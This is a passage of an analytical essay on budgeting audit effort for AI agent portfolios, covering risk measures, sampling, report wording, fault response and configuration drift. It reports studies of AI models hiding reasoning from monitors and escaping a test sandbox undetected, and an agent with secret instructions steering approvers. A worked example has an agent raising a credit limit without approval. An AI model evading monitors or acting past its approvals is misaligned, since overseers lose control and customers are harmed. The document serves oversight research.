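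This is a better rule than counting every agent or none, but it works only if the agents are alike. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would count as 174 people if they all did the same work, but they don't. The assessor would first have to sort them by task, permissions and tools, and the number of distinct kinds would then probably be a better basis for audit time than the number of copies.

### Volume, compute and measured capability

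An assessor could instead base effort on the **volume of decisions**. Volume tracks how many people a system can affect, and regulators already use it to decide who needs an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires yearly independent audits of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Volume is a less useful basis for setting the amount of work. The sample an assessor needs hardly grows with the population, although a system with a huge audience has to meet a stricter standard. Volume is also easy to manipulate, because a company can merge ten short agent runs into one long one or put a hundred decisions into a single output.

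The same volume can also require very different amounts of checking, which an audit rule based on volume would not account for. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%, using six document tasks from financial services run on four AI models. With a plain tool, the person would have to review all of it, because nothing indicated which parts were doubtful. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, though the remaining errors exceeded the limit in three of 20 cases.

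Pistillo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 4,000 years of full-time work to read. A computer could verify the resulting proof without anyone reading all that text, but an auditor who wants to know whether the agents broke any rules along the way can't skip most of it.

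**Training compute**, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a rough guide to what it can do. Its main advantage is that a developer knows it before the model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. A developer can make a model more capable while staying below a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by having the model do more computation when it answers. Compute also can't help divide effort within the invented portfolio, because every system built on the same base model would have the same figure.

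**Measured capability** is a more relevant measure. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR and AI developers use it to track progress. But a developer can lower the score by submitting a weaker version or setting the model up badly, and a model that recognises the test may not show its full ability.

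These measures have two other weaknesses, even when everyone is honest. First, they lag, according to METR (2026), because nobody can observe a capability until some model has it. Second, tests run out of tasks that are hard enough. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

Capability also grows too fast for audit time to rise in proportion to it. Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling time at roughly four months, at which rate a five-day audit would take 40 days after one year and 2,560 days after three. Adding one day for each doubling would add only three days a year, but the choice of one day would be arbitrary. It makes more sense to use capability as a trigger. For instance, the assessor could move an agent into a group that gets longer inspections when it is first able to finish a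 day's work alone.

### Autonomy, permissions and harm

**Levels of autonomy** describe how much an AI system does before a person steps in. Pistillo and colleagues use a scale for AI research that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives Anthropic's own figures on this scale. Wheatley (2026) covered its release in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve.

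An average like this can hide the cases that most need an audit. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may be slightly involved in most work while AI leads every task in one line of research. They want developers to report automation levels for each type of task and to flag any research in which no person is in charge of any step. A California state agency has recommended making such reports on automation levels mandatory.

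A company can lower its autonomy rating by adding a person who approves everything. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. Adding an approver who is so easily steered lowers the rating but changes little else. Planting bad proposals and counting how many the approver rejects would be a better test than asking whether an approver exists.

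**Permissions** are harder to misstate because the access settings record them. They also indicate how much damage an agent could do. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. For research agents, Pistillo and colleagues suggest recording how much compute they can spend without approval, and whether they can reach training runs and the tests used to evaluate models. A team could game a permission-based rating by splitting a dangerous set of permissions between two agents, one that reads personnel files and one that sends email. Rating agents as a group when they can pass work to each other would address this.

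**Potential harm** is ultimately what audits are about, and it already determines the risk classes in EU law and how many medical devices a certifier examines. It is also the hardest of these to measure, and owners can play it down. ISO/IEC 42006 uses something close to it to set certifiers' insurance, but bases audit time on staff numbers. NABCB's checklist shows that certifiers must carry insurance in proportion to their clients' revenue, with a note that the clients' AI systems affect how much damage is possible.

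Permissions and autonomy seem the best basis for deciding how much effort to spend on each system. Auditors can check both from logs and settings, and both change when the risk changes. The harm a system could cause then determines which faults auditors look for and how sure they need to be.

### Levels of assurance and resident assessors

The time an audit needs also depends on how much the auditor is willing to trust the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels that reflect this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception.

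| Level | What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, and the starting point for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | More non-public information and a view of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Not yet feasible; pilot projects first |
| 4 | Not yet feasible; would rule out material deception |

Auditors' access should grow with the audit level and can include model internals, training processes, records of compute use and decisions, and interviews with staff. Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, this scheme sets effort by how much confidence people need in the result. A ten-person company with a very capable model could need a level 2 audit, while a 150-person bank with four simple tools would not.

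METR's recent work at Anthropic gives an idea of what deep access takes. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to models, so its work is little guide to what such an audit would cost at market rates.

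Although METR had access, outsiders could not check its reasoning. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much compute goes to safety was dropped midway through the project. More auditor days would not have solved either problem.

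Anthropic and OpenAI have both since given assessors longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that will work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

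If METR's six people worked at Anthropic full time, they would put in about 1,300 auditor days a year, a hundred times the 13 days in the last row of the certifiers' table for producers. Each of them would still have 5,000 agents to keep track of. They also wouldn't have to rely on a yearly visit that everyone can prepare for, and this advantage may be worth as much as the extra days.

### Models that are harder to monitor

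Any estimate of audit time depends on how much an hour of review reveals, and that amount may be shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people and software follow what a model is doing have weakened in newer models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some weakened faster than the institute had expected.

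*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's tests of how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A reviewer of such a run sees the answer but not the reasoning, so a bad reason for a reasonable-looking action is harder to notice.

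Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

In a third test, models were told to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by a code name, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

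The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. Because some attempts failed without the monitor's help, the figure is also not the share of escapes that the monitor missed. The direction of the trend is clear, however, and AISI sees no sign that it will reverse by itself, though it still considers monitoring useful.

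This matters for the audit budget because halving reviewers' sensitivity roughly doubles the sample. A certifier's table has no row for this.

### A budget from the bottom up

An assessor can list the work and add it up instead of starting from a single number. The following budget covers a year of auditing the invented portfolio of 600 systems. It keeps the 20 agents in the three earlier groups of search, email and account changes. It divides the systems that make decisions about people into five groups by purpose, and puts the low-stakes tools in a single group.

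Each month, reviewers check enough items in each group to have a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affects 5% of the group's items. If reviewers notice the fault in 70% of the affected items they check, they need to check 85 items.

| Work in a year | Auditor days |
|---|---|
| Compare the inventory with purchasing, network and compute records | 40 |
| Check 107 declarations of low risk, two hours each | 27 |
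| Inspect the 20 agents' permissions and controls, three days each | 60 |
| Inspect 40 other systems, two days each | 80 |
| Read 3,060 agent runs, 30 minutes each | 191 |
| Check 5,100 decisions about people, ten minutes each | 106 |
| Check 1,020 outputs of low-stakes tools, one minute each | 2 |
| Plant 96 faults in agent runs and follow them, 90 minutes each | 18 |
| Plan the work and write reports | 60 |
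| Total | 584 |

At 220 working days a year, 584 days is the work of two to three auditors. Most of the times are assumptions, which an assessor would replace with measured ones after the first few months. A certifier would spend 17.5 days on an organisation with 150 people in several AI roles. The certifier examines the management system, while this budget is mostly for examining the AI, so those 17.5 days would include almost none of the work in the table.

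Now suppose the agents become twice as autonomous. Each run is twice as long before a person looks at it, so each run takes an hour to read. Each agent has twice as many permissions, so inspecting an agent takes six days. Separately, suppose reviewers' sensitivity on agent runs falls from 70% to 35%, which raises the monthly sample in each agent group from 85 runs to 170.

| Auditor days a year | Now | Autonomy doubled | Sensitivity halved | Both |
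|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent runs | 191 | 383 | 383 | 765 |
| Inspecting agents | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Planting faults | 18 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| Everything else | 315 | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Total | 584 | 842 | 776 | 1,224 |

When both happen, reading takes four times as long and the total budget slightly more than doubles, to the work of five or six people. The last column may be the most realistic, because longer runs are harder to follow and AISI's findings suggest that newer models write down less of their reasoning. The certifier's base time remains 17.5 days because nobody has joined or left the organisation, though the percentage adjustments might add a few days.

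Doubling the number of agents would have a smaller effect if the new ones were copies. Reviewers would still read 85 runs from each of the same three groups, and only the inspections of individual agents might increase. A fourth kind of agent with new permissions would add 85 runs a month, or about 64 auditor days a year at the original reading time. The number of distinct kinds therefore matters more than the 30,000 or the 5.7.

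A sensible rule would set a base time for the management system from headcount, then add time for the AI systems themselves based on groups, run length and measured sensitivity. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard on which ISO/IEC 42006 builds, already requires certifiers to consider complexity, outsourcing, earlier results and the risks of the client's activities. The added time would give these factors much more weight, and others could check how it was calculated.

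### Cost, scarce auditors and disputed measures

If an auditor day costs $1,500, the audit budget rises from about $880,000 to $1.8 million a year when autonomy doubles and sensitivity halves. For 600 systems, the higher budget is about $3,000 per system. A large bank can afford that, but a ten-person firm with thousands of agents might not be able to.

Still, if the audit budget depends on what agents are permitted to do, the owner can reduce it by restricting them. If the five account-changing agents needed approval for every change, they could join one of the other agent groups and the third sample would be unnecessary. That would save about 64 auditor days a year now, or 255 in the most demanding case. Under a headcount rule, the same precaution would save at most a few percent. The small firm has the same choice, and if it can't afford to have anyone check what its agents do with customers'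 money, that is a reason to restrict them.

A shortage of qualified auditors may limit effort more than money does. An auditor of agents has to understand the technology, the business and audit methods, and few people understand all three. NABCB's checklist lets a team share these skills among its members, but the team still needs all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation scheme for auditors and warns against growing so fast that quality suffers. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of embedded assessors, which suggests that the field is small.

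Because experts are scarce, the assessor should drop the rule that assigns nine days of their time to four simple tools and use that time more selectively. In the budget above, a reviewer with modest training could do most of the 106 days of checking decisions, while the specialists concentrate on the agents and planting faults. If the specialists still can't cover the sample, the assessor should report the weaker conclusion that a smaller sample supports.

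Capability and autonomy can be harder to agree on than headcount, which is the remaining objection to using them. A certifier and a client who disagree about whether an agent is at level 3 or level 4 have no payroll record to settle it, and a client with a strong negotiator will get the lower number. A few coarse groups based on permissions would leave less to dispute than a capability score, because whether an agent can move money, send email outside the company or start other agents is a matter of fact. Permissions are about as easy to verify as a payroll, and the case of the 240 staff shows that people dispute headcount too. Wrong answers would also be easier to catch. For example, if a client declared that an agent can't make payments, the first payment in the agent's log would disprove it.

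## Reporting what a sample shows and deciding when to look again

Auditors who use a smaller sample have to accept a weaker conclusion. The wording of that conclusion matters because most people who rely on an audit read it without ever seeing the sample.

### Wording a clean result

Suppose reviewers draw 299 of October's 2,000 agent runs at random, check them for actions that broke the company's approval policy, and find none. The auditor can report that the review found no violations in 299 randomly drawn runs and that, at 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of October's runs contained a violation this review could detect. The company's marketing team might prefer "independent auditors found our AI agents more than 99% safe", but that claim is too broad because the review covered only one policy and one month.

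The marketing version is misleading. The reviewers checked one policy, but "safe" suggests they looked for every kind of harm. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 20 violations a month. If reviewers notice only 70% of violations, the limit on the true rate is about 1.4%, which is why the auditor refers to the detectable rate. Readers will also assume the claim applies to the agents they are using now, so the auditor should name the month and the policy next to the result.

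The result also doesn't show that the agents never break the policy. If one run in 1,000 broke it, a random sample of 299 runs would still contain no violations 74% of the time.

A sample can't support a claim like the law firm's, that a person approves every external email, because an exception may be among the emails nobody checked. Zhao's testable version is that all of the agent's external emails with attachments in March complied with version 3 of a named policy. This claim is narrower, since it leaves out emails without attachments and a person can approve a batch at once under it. The auditor should print both versions so readers can see the difference. Even complete records wouldn't show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

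### Projecting random and targeted findings

In financial audits, the PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires auditors to report their best estimate of the total error in the accounts they tested, including errors projected from samples. Counting only the errors they found would understate the total. In the earlier example of 60 inspected systems, reviewers found 16 faulty systems, but the weighted estimate for the portfolio was 70. The auditor should give both numbers and add that the estimate is typically off by about 50.

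Findings from targeted items can't be part of such a projection. Suppose complaints lead an assessor to inspect eight of a company's 30 hiring systems, and four are faulty. The assessor can report that at least four of the 30 are faulty. Projecting the 50% rate onto all 30 would give 15 faulty systems, but the true number could be anywhere from four to 26. Nobody knows how likely a faulty system is to attract a complaint, so the assessor has no basis for weighting the results.

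Results from targeted systems don't by themselves show that the other systems are sound, even when no targeted system has a fault. That inference depends on whether the risk score can pick out faulty systems, and a search that found no faults is no evidence that it can.

### What the auditor has to disclose

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit report should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. The scope should include what the auditor left out and why, for instance because the company denied access. Zhao adds that the auditor should fix the policy, the period, the records and the rule for reaching a verdict before reading any records, so that no one can adjust the claim to fit the results.

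For the 299 runs, the main entries might look like this:

| What the auditor states | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision rule | Fewer than 1% of runs detectably break version 3 of the approval policy; accepted only if all 299 comply |
| Population | All runs that the 20 agents completed in October |
| Frame and its gaps | The agents' log of 2,000 runs, which lacks six emails that the mail gateway recorded |
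| Selection rule | Random, with published software and a seed from public dice rolls |
| Who chose the items | The auditor, after the company had fixed the list |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 70%, measured with 100 planted faults (95% range 60% to 79%) |
| Items refused or missing | Three of the 299 transcripts |
| System versions | Each agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions and filters |

The three missing transcripts change the conclusion. The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, requires an auditor who can't test a selected item, even by another suitable method, to count it as an error. The auditor may replace an item only if the test doesn't apply to it, as when someone cancelled a run before the agent did anything. With three errors in 299 runs, the limit on the detectable rate rises from 1% to about 2.6%, and the claim fails. Dropping the three transcripts would have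 kept the limit at about 1%, which would give a company a reason to lose the transcripts of bad runs.

Sensitivity is also uncertain. Even if the company found the three transcripts and they were clean, the limit on the true rate would be 1.4% at a sensitivity of 70%, but 1.7% at 60%.

Recording only the model version isn't enough. Zhao notes that a draft US government standard on AI documentation covers only data sets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. Documentation that follows it might still match the model in use after someone had removed an approval step from the system.

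*Frontier AI Auditing* would let companies correct factual errors in a draft and have the auditor record their objections. It also allows a shorter public version to protect sensitive information. That version should still disclose who chose the items and how many were missing, because readers can't work these out themselves.

### When reviewers find a fault

A fault can be serious even if the estimated rate is low. The PCAOB treats these as separate matters: evaluating a sample doesn't determine what the auditor should do about the nature and cause of a particular error. For AI systems, a reasonable procedure has five steps:

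1. Restrict the system at once, in proportion to the possible harm. A person might have to approve every action of the kind that went wrong.
2. Find out whether the fault is isolated. The assessor should assume that it isn't until there is evidence. If only one run in a group of 500 were faulty, a random sample of 85 would include it just 17% of the time.
3. Search for other systems that share the cause, which could be a model, an instruction, a tool or a data source.
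4. Enlarge the sample to learn how common the fault is, or inspect the whole stratum if each faulty item needs its own remedy, such as a refund.
5. Test the repair before lifting the restriction.

Enlarging a sample after seeing a fault can make the audit too lenient. Suppose the assessor planned to clear a group if 85 runs were all clean, which at 70% sensitivity is enough to rule out a 5% fault rate. Reviewers find one fault, so the assessor has them read 49 more runs and clears the group if those are clean. This gives the group two chances to pass, which raises the probability of clearing a group with 5% faulty runs from about 5% to more than 7%. One fault in 134 runs would have been acceptable only if the assessor had fixed that plan in advance. Unless the original plan allowed for a second stage, the assessor should report the estimated rate without clearing the group.

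### One faulty run and 12 restricted agents

Suppose all 20 agents in the invented portfolio use the same base model and each completes about 100 runs a month. In November's sample of 85 runs from the five agents that change accounts, a reviewer finds that one agent raised a customer's credit limit without approval. It had asked the approval service for permission, received no reply, and proceeded anyway.

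The assessor has a person approve every change by all five agents until the cause is clear. This takes two hours each working day, at five minutes for each of about 24 runs. Testers then replay the run with the approval service switched off, changing one thing at a time. They repeat each test 20 times because the model doesn't always behave the same way.

| Version tested | Went ahead without approval |
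|---|---|
| The agent as found | 14 of 20 |
| Instructions from before the last update | 13 of 20 |
| Approval service replies "refused" | 0 of 20 |
| Different base model | 2 of 20 |

The fault recurs, mainly when this base model gets no reply from the approval service. The last update to the instructions didn't cause it.

The seven email agents use the same service, so the assessor restricts them too. The eight search agents never need approval, so they can carry on. The assessor also looks for other systems on the same base model that wait for a reply from another service, and finds a loan system that requests credit reports. In 20 tests with the report missing, it never approves a loan. This is only moderately reassuring, because a system that wrongly approved a loan in 10% of such cases would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20 tests.

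Next, the assessor checks past runs. The approval service's own log, which the agents can't edit, shows 60 unanswered requests in three months, each from a different run. People read all 60 runs in 30 hours. The account agents went ahead in 15 of their 24 runs, and the email agents in four of their 36. The company has to examine the effects of all 19 actions and correct any harm.

The auditor should report the 19 cases separately from the random sample, because they come from a search for a known pattern. The 15 account cases are 1% of the roughly 1,500 runs those agents completed. At that rate, reviewers who read 85 runs a month and catch 70% of the account faults in them will find none in 55% of months, so it isn't surprising if they found none in the two previous samples.

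If the service had lost its log for one week, the assessor couldn't have told which of that week's runs had unanswered requests. Reviewers would then have had to read all of that week's runs by the account agents and the email agents. The account agents' runs alone, about 115, would have taken 58 hours to read.

The company fixes the fault by making its account and email software block any action that has no recorded approval. This is safer than telling the agents to wait, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Testers replay the failure five times on each of the 12 agents, and the software blocks every unapproved action. The assessor then lifts the restriction, but the fix has changed all 12 agents, so some earlier results for them are out of date.

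### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is the growing difference between the system that auditors examined and the one in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds.

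Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, distinguishes changes to the model, to the surrounding system (such as its tools and instructions), to safeguards and to human oversight. Under general EU guidance on product rules, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected. An assessor can apply the same principle:

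| Change | Results that lapse | Results that usually remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Fault rates for every system that uses it | Inspections of access settings |
| New instructions | Fault rates for that agent | Inspection of its permissions |
| New tool or permission | Fault rates and permission inspection for that agent | Results for agents that exchange no work with it |
| Weaker filter or less human review | Any result that relied on the safeguard | Tests done without it |

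A change to one system can also invalidate results for another that has not changed. In Schnurr's example, one hospital system estimates the risk to surgical patients, and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system may now get scores outside the range on which its developers validated it, so its alarms could get worse.

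The assessor can also detect drift by repeating the earlier checks that the tested version is the one in use, which compare hashes and answers to the same questions. A supplier may replace a model without changing its name, so the company can also use its contract to require the supplier to give notice of such changes.

### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, when such a system undergoes a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines this as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The examples in *Recital 128* include a new operating system or software architecture.

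Schnurr applies this test to a retailer's system for screening job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether retraining the system on the latest year of applications or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist is a substantial change. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates.

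Providers can therefore reduce later reassessments by describing planned changes broadly at the start. Fewer reassessments are reasonable for routine maintenance, since companies might otherwise put off useful improvements. But a planned change can raise the fault rate, so an assessor should draw new samples after some changes that the law doesn't treat as substantial.

The test is also hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, because most have no initial conformity assessment to compare with. An agent with new tools might start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has discussed measuring how much a general-purpose model's behaviour changes after a modification, to help decide whether the modified model counts as a new one.

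The definition has applied since February 2025, but the high-risk requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Under this amendment, systems already in use when the requirements start must comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Owners of other old systems therefore have a reason to avoid major improvements.

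Official guidance is incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and aren't binding. According to Schnurr, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared.

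### Fixed cycles and triggers

A fixed audit cycle is easy to plan and doesn't depend on anyone reporting a change, but its results can go out of date quickly. If an agent's configuration changes at random six times a year, a yearly inspection describes the version in use for only about two months of the year.

Inspecting after every change keeps results current but takes much more auditor time. At three days per inspection, inspecting 20 agents that each change six times a year would take 360 auditor days, compared with 60 for yearly inspections. A change can also fail to trigger an inspection if a team doesn't report it or splits a large update into small ones. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, though this would add to companies' compliance work.

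*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes combining the two approaches. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at set intervals, and review systems after major releases or serious incidents. In between, software would monitor behaviour and configuration for changes. The paper acknowledges that experts don't yet agree on how large a change should require recertification.

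For the 20 agents, the assessor could require a full three-day inspection after any change in permissions and a half-day check after other changes. If one of each agent's six yearly changes affects permissions, this takes 5.5 days per agent a year, or 110 days in all. Any agent that has gone a year without a full inspection should get one, and a serious incident should lead to an immediate review even if the configuration hasn't changed. The monthly random samples should continue, because users can give an agent new kinds of work without anyone changing its settings.
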